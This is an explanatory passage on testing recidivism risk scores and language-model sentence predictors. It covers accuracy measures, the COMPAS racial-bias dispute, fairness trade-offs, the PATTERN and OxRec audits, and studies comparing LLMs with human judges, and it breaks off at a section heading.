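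Testing a risk score has the same weakness as training it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data used to evaluate a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. A diversion tool could pass every test on past probationers and still be wrong about the first people it keeps out of prison. The safest course is to widen diversion in stages and check the outcomes after each stage.

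### Where to put the cut-off

Suppose a developer tests a score on 1,000 people, of whom 300 reoffend. At the chosen cut-off, 165 of the 300 who reoffend (55%) count as high risk, as do 175 of the 700 who do not (25%). The 25% is the false positive rate.

Of the 340 people with the high-risk label, 165 reoffend, or 49%. Of the 660 without it, 135 reoffend, or 20%. The label is informative, because people who have it reoffend more than twice as often as people who don't. But just over half of the people with the label do not reoffend, so a judge who assumes they all will is wrong more often than right.

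The share of correct predictions is the simplest measure of accuracy, but it is a poor guide. This score classifies 690 people correctly, 165 who reoffend and 525 who don't. A rule that labeled everyone low risk would classify 700 correctly without identifying any reoffenders.

Researchers usually report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC here is about 0.71, if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. The cut-off is 0.67 standard deviations above the non-reoffenders' average, because a quarter of them score above it, and 0.13 below the reoffenders' average, because 55% of them do. The two averages are therefore 0.80 standard deviations apart. Dividing by √2 gives 0.57, and 71% of a standard bell curve lies below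 that value.

These numbers are realistic. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a tool called OxRec on 1,770 people, 31% of whom reoffended within a year. OxRec's AUC was 0.71.

The developer can move the cut-off without changing the score at all. On the same two bell curves, a higher and a lower cut-off would give these results:

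| Cut-off | Reoffenders flagged (of 300) | Others flagged (of 700) | Flagged people who reoffend | Unflagged people who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 95 | 70 | 58% | 25% |
| Original | 165 | 175 | 49% | 20% |
| Lower | 236 | 350 | 40% | 15% |

Using the lower cut-off instead of the original catches 71 more reoffenders but wrongly flags 175 more people, about five for every two caught. A court can use statistics to measure this trade-off but not to decide whether it is acceptable, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative. The decision also depends on how the tool is used, since 175 mistakes are easier to accept when the label leads to an offer of drug treatment than when it leads to prison.

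A court that thinks both errors equally bad should pick the higher cut-off, which produces 275 mistakes, compared with 310 for the original and 414 for the lower one. But Verrey and colleagues mention a criminal justice agency that considered paroling one future murderer as bad as wrongly denying parole to ten low-risk prisoners. If our court applied that ratio to ordinary reoffending, the weighted total of mistakes would be 64 × 10 + 350 = 990 at the lower cut-off and 1,525 at the original one. Flagging all 1,000 people would bring the total down to 700, so the court would gain almost nothing from having the score. Anyone who proposes a ratio like this should check what it implies before a developer builds it into the tool.

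Predicting rarer crimes is harder still. Suppose that only 110 of the 1,000 people commit a violent crime, as in the Broward County data, and that the score separates them from the rest equally well. The original cut-off would flag about 61 of the 110 and 223 of the others, so only 21% of flagged people would commit a violent crime, compared with 7% of those passed as safe. A court that accepted at most 3 violent reoffenders for every 100 people diverted would have to lower the cut-off until only about 180 of the 1,000 qualified, which might be too few to justify buying the tool.

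### Whether a 30% risk means 30%

The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people. If a developer halved every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, although every number the judge saw would be wrong. Courts therefore also need to know a tool's calibration, which is how closely its predicted risks match observed reoffending rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30% risk will reoffend.

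Calibration matters for labels as well. Fazel and colleagues point out that people labelled high risk might reoffend at a rate of 30% or 70%, and that the AUC alone cannot show which. Only 2 of the 36 studies they reviewed reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for sex offenders. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, so a stated risk of 20% would on average have meant about 10%. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but the estimate was so uncertain that the tool might have been well calibrated.

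Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix if someone looks for it. If a tool was built in a place with more crime, a court can keep the points and use its own records to attach new percentages to them. The court must first follow enough local people for long enough.

### What independent tests show

A model looks more accurate on the cases used to build it than on new ones, so a fair test needs new people, preferably from the courts that will use the tool. Researchers with no stake in the result should run the test. Fazel and colleagues searched for such tests of 11 tools commonly used at sentencing and found 36 studies covering 597,665 people. In 27 of the studies, none of the authors had developed the tool. Among the 16 of those 27 that had more than 500 participants, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

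The LSI-R was the best-studied tool, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69 in six large independent studies. The PCRA, a federal tool for people under supervision, reached 0.73 in two studies, but the reviewers warn against ranking tools on so few results. Only its developers had tested OASys, and no eligible study had tested the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which Virginia uses to recommend diversion. Small studies and studies by developers tended to report higher AUCs. The reviewers judged that 14 of the 16 main studies had a high risk of bias, though they add that their checklist came from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime.

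A risk tool can perform worse when it is used in a new place. OxRec, for example, had an AUC of 0.76 in an earlier test but 0.71 in England. Fazel helped develop OxRec and co-wrote the English study, so neither test is independent by the standard of Fazel's own review.

Pretrial tools perform similarly. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six instruments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73. Desmarais and colleagues describe the results as typically good to excellent, whereas Fazel and colleagues describe a range with a slightly higher top as poor to moderate. Verrey and colleagues follow guidance that counts any AUC of 0.71 or more as excellent. Because these labels are inconsistent, a court should ignore them and ask the vendor for a table like the one above, made from local cases.

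### Scores against people

A modestly accurate risk score may still be useful if judges predict worse without it. Dressel and Farid's study became famous because it suggested that almost anyone could predict as well as the COMPAS risk score. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

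Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Each description contained only five facts, all relevant. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could improve as they went. And because nearly half the defendants reoffended, nobody had to judge a rare event. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, sometimes without the feedback, and added three other sets of cases.

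On the original cases they got much the same result, with 64% accuracy for people given feedback and 65% for COMPAS. When people predicted rearrest for a violent crime, which happened in 11% of cases, they were right 83% of the time with feedback but only 60% without it. They greatly overestimated the risk, although the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes the same error outside the laboratory, where people naturally but wrongly assume that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again.

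COMPAS was 89% accurate on the violent cases, but a rule that predicted no violence from anyone would have been just as accurate. How well people and tools ranked the defendants by risk is more informative. In one set of LSI-R cases, Lin and colleagues gave participants 15 facts about each person and no feedback. The half that participants rated as riskier contained 58% of the eventual reoffenders, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The half that the LSI-R rated as riskier contained 74%, and the figure for the researchers' own statistical model was 80%. In another state the gap was narrower, with 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model. The ten extra facts improved the model's rankings but hardly helped the participants.

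Judges are more like the participants who got no feedback, since they seldom learn what happened to the people they sentenced. But the participants were paid volunteers on a website, and experienced judges might do better. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. Despite this dispute, both experiments show that people can match a formula when they get a few relevant facts and constant correction, neither of which courts provide.

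The New York bail study compared an algorithm with real judges, using data on 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013. State law required the judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so the algorithm predicted that. Its AUC was 0.707. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this figure cannot show whether the algorithm would improve decisions, because that also depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk. Even an excellent algorithm could not help judges whose ranking was already perfect.

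Some of the evidence doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear. The researchers also compared lenient judges with stricter ones who heard a similar mix of cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants. The next fifth had a detention rate 6.6 percentage points higher and 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Detaining defendants in order of predicted risk, highest first, would have achieved the same reduction while raising the detention rate by 2.8 points.

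The main results come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants by risk and judges always follow the ranking. Failures to appear fall by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail falls by about 42% with no more failures to appear. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. To see how much the results depended on this assumption, they tried the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. The reductions shrank to about 14% for failures to appear and 19% for the number in jail.

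They then trained a second model to imitate the judges. Releasing people in the order this model ranked them worked better than the judges' actual decisions. The information that judges saw in court but the database lacked seems to have misled them more often than it helped. In Houston, researchers found a concrete reason behind every unexplained bail decision they checked. Both findings can be true, because a judge may have a reason for a decision even if that reason does not predict what the defendant will do.

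Other comparisons favour the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the PSA's recommendations produced more wrong classifications, including more false positives, than judges deciding alone. They also cite Rambachan's analysis of the New York data, which estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing the decisions affected by those mistakes would clearly help, but whether to replace every decision depends on how one values the different errors. A custom algorithm trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases can evidently outperform many judges, but that isn't evidence that a nine-factor checklist developed elsewhere will.

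Judges' predictions are also harder to test in sentencing than in bail, because a lenient sentence for a risky defendant may reflect the judge's view of blame rather than a poor prediction.

### Machine learning and language models as predictors

Machine learning can find combinations of facts that a simple formula misses, such as a kind of past offence that matters only for older defendants. In the New York data, this helped most in identifying the very riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with logistic regression and found that both methods placed only 31% of the same defendants in the riskiest 1%, out of all those whom either method placed there. Of the defendants placed there only by the algorithm, 54% failed to appear, compared with 40% of those placed there only by the regression. For the riskiest quarter of defendants, the overlap was 73%.

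The advantage often disappears with fewer cases. Verrey and colleagues examined 11 earlier studies that used machine learning to predict reoffending. Logistic regression and its close relatives performed best in five of the seven studies that tried them, and neural networks in one of six. The reported AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, which look better than the figures for sentencing tools, but the developers typically tested on held-back portions of their own data, which is easier than predicting reoffending in a new place. Verrey and colleagues report that their own best models beat the earlier ones, but they also tested on data from the same database they used for training. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think complicated methods gain little here because there are so few inputs: age, record, charges and perhaps employment. Machine learning does best with rich material such as text.

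Language models can read text, but early tests gave them the same short lists of facts. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and two other models on Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants. Although nobody had trained the models for the task, their average accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS. All three predicted reoffending much more often than it happened. Adding a photograph also changed their answers, apparently regardless of what it showed. Stronger models have since replaced these three, but a court should repeat the photograph check on any successor, because a prediction that changes when an irrelevant picture is added is not safe to use.

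*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found no benefit from using a language model's general knowledge to predict which defendants would reoffend. The model's predictions explained nothing beyond what the recorded facts already explained. But the recorded facts also did badly, and even criminal history failed to predict reoffending in those data, so the experiment could hardly have shown what a good model can do.

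The most promising result comes from using LLMs to analyze text. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used LLMs to measure features of what people in a low-security correctional facility wrote to one another. The facility had few other useful facts about them, and the measurements improved predictions of who would return to crime. An LLM might also find useful signs in a pre-sentence report that no checklist records. It might equally pick up the probation officer's opinion of the defendant or writing style, so developers would have to test for that. Once people know that a computer is scoring their letters and messages, some of them will write differently, and developers will have to test the score again.

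## Checking whether errors fall unequally on different groups

An AUC or false positive rate calculated for a whole county can hide large differences between groups. A tool may wrongly flag one group twice as often as another even though its overall figures look respectable. An auditor can check for this by calculating the same figures separately for each group. The best-known audit of this kind led to a dispute in which both sides' figures were correct.

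### The COMPAS dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with four juvenile misdemeanours, had grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter and then abandoned them. Her COMPAS score was 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. His score was 3. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

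Two cases picked because the tool got them wrong are weak evidence, so the reporters also checked thousands of others, using the method described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial assessments, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS calls medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

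| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders the tool missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. After adjusting for criminal record, age, sex and later reoffending, the reporters found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score.

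Northpointe, the tool's developer, pointed to the last row, which shows that flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend. So the label meant about the same thing for both groups. Other researchers who defended the tool found that it was also well calibrated by race across its ten scores.

Each side had chosen a measure that matters to someone in court. A judge who sees a risk label needs to know how likely a defendant with that label is to reoffend. A defendant who was never going to reoffend cares more about how likely the tool was to flag him anyway.

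### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, V the share of flagged people who reoffend, and C the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. The false positive rate F is then

F = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − V) ÷ V) × C

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N, pN people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags C × pN of them. It wrongly flags (1 − V) ÷ V people for each person it flags correctly, so it wrongly flags C × pN × (1 − V) ÷ V people in total. Dividing that total by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives F.

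Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each. In both, 60% of flagged people reoffend and the tool catches 60% of reoffenders.

- With a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 300. Those 300 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. Of the 500 people who do not reoffend, that is 40%.
- With a base rate of 30%, 300 people reoffend and the tool catches 180. It flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly. Of the 700 people who do not reoffend, that is 17%.

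If two groups reoffend at different rates, no redesign can give them equal false positive rates while also keeping two other measures equal across the groups: the share of flagged people who reoffend and the share of reoffenders who are flagged. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

In Broward County, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. With the Black base rate and the white defendants' values of V and C, the formula gives a false positive rate of 38%, so the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups' false positive rates. The rest arose mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, and in doing so also flagged more people who did not reoffend.

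However, the formula uses recorded reoffending rates. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%. An auditor would then calculate an "unavoidable" gap in false positives that came entirely from policing. The Broward data cannot show how much reoffending went unrecorded in each group, so they cannot establish whether the gap there was an unavoidable result of different reoffending rates or an injustice.

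Unequal errors can lead to unequal sentences. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives low-risk defendants the bottom of the sentencing range and high-risk defendants the top. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence length between the groups is the width of the range multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward figures and a 12-month range, Black defendants in this category would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. Real judges do not follow so crude a rule, but they may widen the gap by responding more severely to the same score when the defendant is Black.

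### Later reanalyses and newer audits

The Broward scores are more than ten years old and come from pretrial cases. Researchers keep using them because they are public, but still disagree about whether race affects the scores beyond its links with age and criminal record. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes earlier work that found no such effect, and notes that a model using age alone would produce racial gaps like those ProPublica reported. Its own analysis found a statistically significant effect of race. *Technical Report* (2026) found that race explained more among older defendants and sex more among younger ones. The public data lack many of the facts that COMPAS uses, so an apparent effect of race may partly reflect a missing fact, such as employment.

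In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use causal methods to conclude that race raises the scores and that models like COMPAS worsen the bias already present in the arrest data.

New audits are more useful to a court than further analysis of the Broward County data. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the U.S. Department of Justice to review PATTERN, the risk tool for federal prisons, every year and publish the results. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. PATTERN ranked their risk of reoffending fairly well, with AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. But Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to reoffend than white people with the same score, so the tool overstated their risk relative to that of white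 people.

PATTERN therefore fails the standard that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Among the men it placed in the higher-risk group, 72% of the white men but only 66% of the Black men reoffended within three years. The false positive rate was 19% for white men and 41% for Black men. Base rates explain much less of this gap than they did in Broward County. With the Black men's base rate and the white men's values of V and C, the formula gives a false positive rate of about 25%, which accounts for only about 6 of the 22 points. The other 16 or so arise because the tool flagged a larger share of the Black men who reoffended and was wrong about a larger share of the Black men it flagged.

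The label affects how long people stay in prison. Prisoners who qualify earn 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programmes. Those in the lower-risk group can earn 15 days if their risk does not rise between assessments. A prisoner wrongly placed in the higher-risk group can lose about two months of credit for each year in the programmes.

Results for other tools look more reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the review of pretrial tools by Desmarais and colleagues found similar validity across racial groups in most of its 11 studies, and lower validity for defendants of colour in three. But the results look reassuring partly because those studies mostly compared how often people with the same rating reoffended, which would not reveal unequal false positive rates.

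### How race enters without being an input

Developers commonly leave race out of a score, but other facts, most importantly criminal history, carry some of the same information. In the PATTERN audit, 33% of white men had the lowest level of criminal history, compared with 12% of Black men. A tool cannot separate the effect of conduct on that difference from the effect of policing and charging, because a prior conviction is recorded the same way in either case.

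Age has a similar effect. In the same audit, 29% of white men were over 50, compared with 12% of Black men. A formula that adds points for being young will therefore give Black men higher scores on average, even if it works equally well for everyone of a given age.

Address is a more direct substitute for ethnicity in places where ethnic groups live apart. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, the tool that Beaudry and colleagues tested in England, when it advised judges and prosecutors. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the service used it about 44,000 times a year. The Dutch version deliberately left out migration background but included a neighbourhood score and the person's income. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), found that these two variables could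 lead to discrimination against people with a migration background, but it did not measure how much occurred. According to the country's human rights institute, the constitution and international treaties forbid such variables unless the user adds safeguards, and the probation service had added none. A law professor had warned of the problem in 2020. The service suspended OxRec in February 2026.

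An LLM that reads a whole case file may pick up many more of these clues than a checklist with ten boxes.

### Why leaving out sex can overstate women's risk

Leaving a characteristic out of a risk tool can itself cause errors. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records. Imagine 80 men and 20 women with identical answers on a questionnaire, where half the men and 30% of the women will reoffend. A tool that ignores sex gives all 100 of them a risk of 46%. It understates the men's risk by 4 percentage points and overstates the women's by 16.

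ProPublica found that in Broward County, 61% of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it. PATTERN has separate scoring rules for men and women.

The example diversion tool specified earlier excluded sex on principle, so a court that adopted it would deny diversion to some women whose real risk was below the cut-off. But if the tool included sex, a man would get a higher score than a woman with the same record because he is a man, which is the kind of official generalization that Starr opposes. It is hard to see how to satisfy both objections, so the legislature should choose between them openly.

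Auditors also need to look at race and sex together. In the PATTERN audit, Black men reoffended more often than white men, but Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% compared with 34%). Even so, the tool classified about a fifth of Black women and about a fifth of white women as higher risk.

### Tools that nobody has tested on a group

Sometimes no one has the error rates needed to compare groups. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

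In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada decided partly in Ewert's favour. A statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this duty, because it had long known of concerns that the tests were culturally biased and had kept using them without doing the research it could have done to check. The other two thought the statute only required accurate records of the test scores, not research into whether the tests worked.

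All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including discrimination. He had not proved that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. He could have proved this only with the missing research, so a duty to test the tools helps a prisoner in his position more than a right to sue for bias.

The ruling interprets a statute about prisons and does not bind sentencing courts elsewhere, but its reasoning is relevant to them. Nobody can safely guess whether an untested tool will overestimate or underestimate a group's risk. Of the Native American men whom PATTERN rated lower risk, 53% reoffended, about twice the rate for white men with the same rating, so the danger in their case was that officials would trust a rating that was too low.

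### Remedies and what they cost

Removing inputs such as neighbourhood and income is the easiest remedy to defend. Judging by Dressel and Farid's simple formula, which uses only age and past convictions, this should reduce accuracy only slightly. But those two facts also account for much of the racial difference, so most of the gap would remain, and removing them too would leave little to base a prediction on. A developer could instead add race as an input and correct the overstatement directly, but in the United States that would probably violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

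Measuring a different outcome may help if arrests are the source of the bias. The Federal Bureau of Prisons began work in 2023 on measuring new convictions instead, but a year later the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready. Developers would also need records on more people and a longer follow-up period.

Predicting violent crime instead of any reoffending, which a court may want to do for other reasons, can widen the gap. In the PATTERN audit, 50% of Black men and 43% of white men reoffended within three years, but 25% and 13% were rearrested for a violent crime. If V and C were equal for both groups, the formula would give Black men a false positive rate about 1.3 times that of white men for any reoffending and 2.2 times for violent rearrest.

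Separate cut-offs for each group can equalize the error rates, and Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice in some cases. But a flagged person's chance of reoffending then depends on their group. Suppose the court sets cut-offs for the two invented groups that flag 60% of people who reoffend and 30% of people who don't in each group. Then 67% of flagged people reoffend in one group and only 46% in the other. Two defendants with the same score could also receive different labels because of their race, and American courts would probably forbid that too.

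False positive rates can be made equal while the label keeps the same meaning for each group, but only by missing many more reoffenders in one group. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. It is more realistic to let the label's meaning differ slightly between groups, which allows a wide range of error rates. Officials can also move a single cut-off for everyone, which avoids classifying people by race. The U.S. attorney general did this with PATTERN in 2022, which reduced the racial impact but did not eliminate it.

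Critics of such adjustments say they sacrifice public safety, because a model constrained to be fair predicts less accurately. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that the critics measure accuracy against rearrests. If arrest records exaggerate one group's offending, some of the lost accuracy was only in predicting whom police arrest. That is a good reason not to assume that the adjustments reduce public safety, but it doesn't rule this out, since nobody has a record of the true offending rates.

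The last option is to let the score reduce punishment but never increase it. No one would then serve extra time because of a false positive, provided judges do not raise the sentence they start from. But leniency would still be unequal. If Broward County had offered diversion to everyone with a low COMPAS score, 77% of white defendants who did not reoffend would have qualified, compared with 55% of Black defendants who did not reoffend. For a diversion tool, we would still combine this option with fewer inputs and one cut-off for everyone, because allowing only reductions limits the harm from errors that the other remedies cannot remove.

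### The table an auditor should ask for

The auditor should ask for the figures below for local people, broken down by sex and, separately, by age. A second version should count convictions instead of arrests. Figures for small groups need margins of error. The PATTERN audit included only 96 Asian women, one of whom was rearrested for violence, so their figures for violent crime are almost meaningless. The auditor should also ask how many days in custody the label added or removed for each group.

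The share of flagged people who reoffended is the first column to read. If it differs between groups, a flag implies a different likelihood of reoffending for each group, and the developer has a problem to fix. If it is equal but the false positive rates differ, the formula shows how much of that gap comes from differences in base rates, the groups' overall rates of reoffending. The figures here are for PATTERN's general score for men released in the 2019 fiscal year and followed for three years.

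| Group | Men | Reoffended | Flagged as higher risk | Flagged men who reoffended | Unflagged men who reoffended | False positive rate | Reoffenders missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,869 | 43% | 38% | 72% | 26% | 19% | 37% | 0.80 |
| Black | 14,750 | 50% | 59% | 66% | 28% | 41% | 23% | 0.75 |
| Hispanic | 7,514 | 42% | 39% | 66% | 27% | 23% | 39% | 0.77 |
| Native American | 1,421 | 72% | 65% | 83% | 53% | 41% | 25% | 0.73 |
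| Asian | 582 | 28% | 26% | 67% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 0.86 |

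## Testing language models that propose a sentence

No later event can prove a proposed sentence right, so researchers compare it with the one a judge imposed, the ones a panel of judges would choose, or the one the same system proposes after someone changes a fact that should not matter.

Developers build these systems in two ways. Some train a model on thousands of past cases to predict the term a judge would usually impose, so it copies judges' habits by design. Others give a general-purpose LLM the facts and the law and ask it for a sentence. That model was trained on news, textbooks and arguments about punishment as well as judgments, and nobody can say exactly whose views its answer reflects. The prompt may also include legal arguments. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted case outcomes accurately after being given arguments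 that an LLM had written for each side.

### How a sentence predictor works

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, built a predictor for Chinese criminal cases called MSR². One of their examples is a man named Deng, who cheated someone in Hunan province out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. He confessed and repaid the money, and the victim forgave him. Chinese law allows up to three years in prison for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one, but a separate Hunan rule sets the local threshold for "huge" at 50,000 yuan. The system handles the case like this:

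1. A small LLM, Qwen3-8B, reads the facts and writes a first analysis.
2. It lists the facts that affect the sentence, such as the amount, the confession and the victim's forgiveness.
3. When it needs a legal rule, it writes a search query and names the source to search. It can choose from 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 law books, 10.7 million criminal judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines.
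4. A search program returns the three best matches, and the model continues its analysis with them.
5. It proposes a term. For Deng it proposed three years, as the judge had.

An earlier system that relied on statutes and past cases missed the Hunan threshold and proposed one to two years.

Chen and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many cases and responses that earn higher rewards become more likely. The reward is 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P. O is 1 if the proposed term falls in the same band as the judge's and 0 otherwise. P is a mark between 0 and 1 that a larger LLM gives to the list of facts from step 2. If P is 0.7, the reward is 0.94 for the right band and 0.14 for a wrong one. Without P, a lucky guess would earn as much as a correct band reached by sound reasoning. The larger LLM's marks had a correlation of 0.59 with those of legal experts, close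 to the 0.64 among the experts.

The final test also uses bands. The ten bands range from six months or less to more than ten years, and a prediction counts as correct if it falls in the same band as the judge's sentence.

| System | Correct band, main test set | Correct band, second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked directly | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, asked directly | 38% | 37% |
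| Simple classifier based on word counts | 42% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on past sentences | 42% | 38% |
| MSR² | 46% | 44% |

MSR² did best, but on the main dataset it beat a decades-old word-counting method by only four percentage points. Its accuracy also depends heavily on the most common sentence lengths. With each range of lengths weighted equally, it chose the right one only about 31% of the time. The researchers also excluded cases with several charges, life sentences, death sentences or no prison term, and so left out many of the decisions judges find hardest.

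Scoring by bands hides the size of the mistakes. A prediction one month over a boundary counts the same as one that is wrong by eight years. A court should ask for the average error in months, the share of cases in which the error exceeded a year, and how often two judges would choose the same band for the same file. Without that last figure, nobody can tell whether 46% is poor or close to the best possible. The facts in such datasets also come from the judgments, which judges write after deciding the sentence and may word to support it. Predicting a sentence from the raw file before the hearing would be harder.

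*AR-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests in which models must find and correct mistakes in judgments, still lists predicting prison terms among the main unsolved problems in judgment prediction.

### Asking a general-purpose model for a decision

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026), a University of Haifa study, compared three LLMs (GPT, Gemini and Claude) with 123 retired judges. The judges and the models chose sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's were. The researchers suggest that a properly prompted LLM can therefore sentence more accurately than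 a human judge.

A second Haifa study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph, 2026), used real cases and found a strong correlation between the sentences LLMs proposed and those the courts had imposed. Repeated runs gave similar answers, as did different models. The proposed sentences were also about as severe as the real ones. Correlation alone doesn't show this, because a model that added two years to every real sentence would still correlate perfectly with the judges. The team posted its data in October 2024, so newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

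The most detailed comparison of language models with American judges concerned an appeal against a conviction rather than a sentence. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 U.S. federal judges had decided a war crimes case. The defendant, a general, had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Half the judges read a precedent that supported the conviction, and half read one that opposed it. Some judges read that the defendant regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and others that he mocked the tribunal, though his attitude had no bearing on the legal question.

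Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, the model upheld the conviction every time. On the same test, 91% of the law students and 40% of the judges had upheld it, though only about eight judges saw that version. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4o and the students followed precedent, while the judges responded to sympathy for the defendant, though none of them mentioned it in their written reasons.

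The researchers repeated the test with other settings and newer models, including o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and three versions of Gemini. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the model behaved more like the students than the judges. The exception was GPT-4.1, which tended to follow the precedent at one randomness setting and to do the opposite at another. Gemini 3 Pro, which was the newest of these models but now has successors itself, followed precedent and showed no effect of sympathy.

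Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals, because otherwise we would have to believe that students are also better judges than the professionals. But the experiment cannot show that the judges' experience improved their decisions in this case. It is also weak evidence about sentencing, where remorse and later good conduct often should count, so a model that ignored them could decide this appeal correctly and still make mistakes at a sentencing hearing. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, the defendant's attitude made no significant difference to its decisions. A court would therefore need to check that a model can take remorse into account when the law requires it.

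### Changing a fact that should not matter

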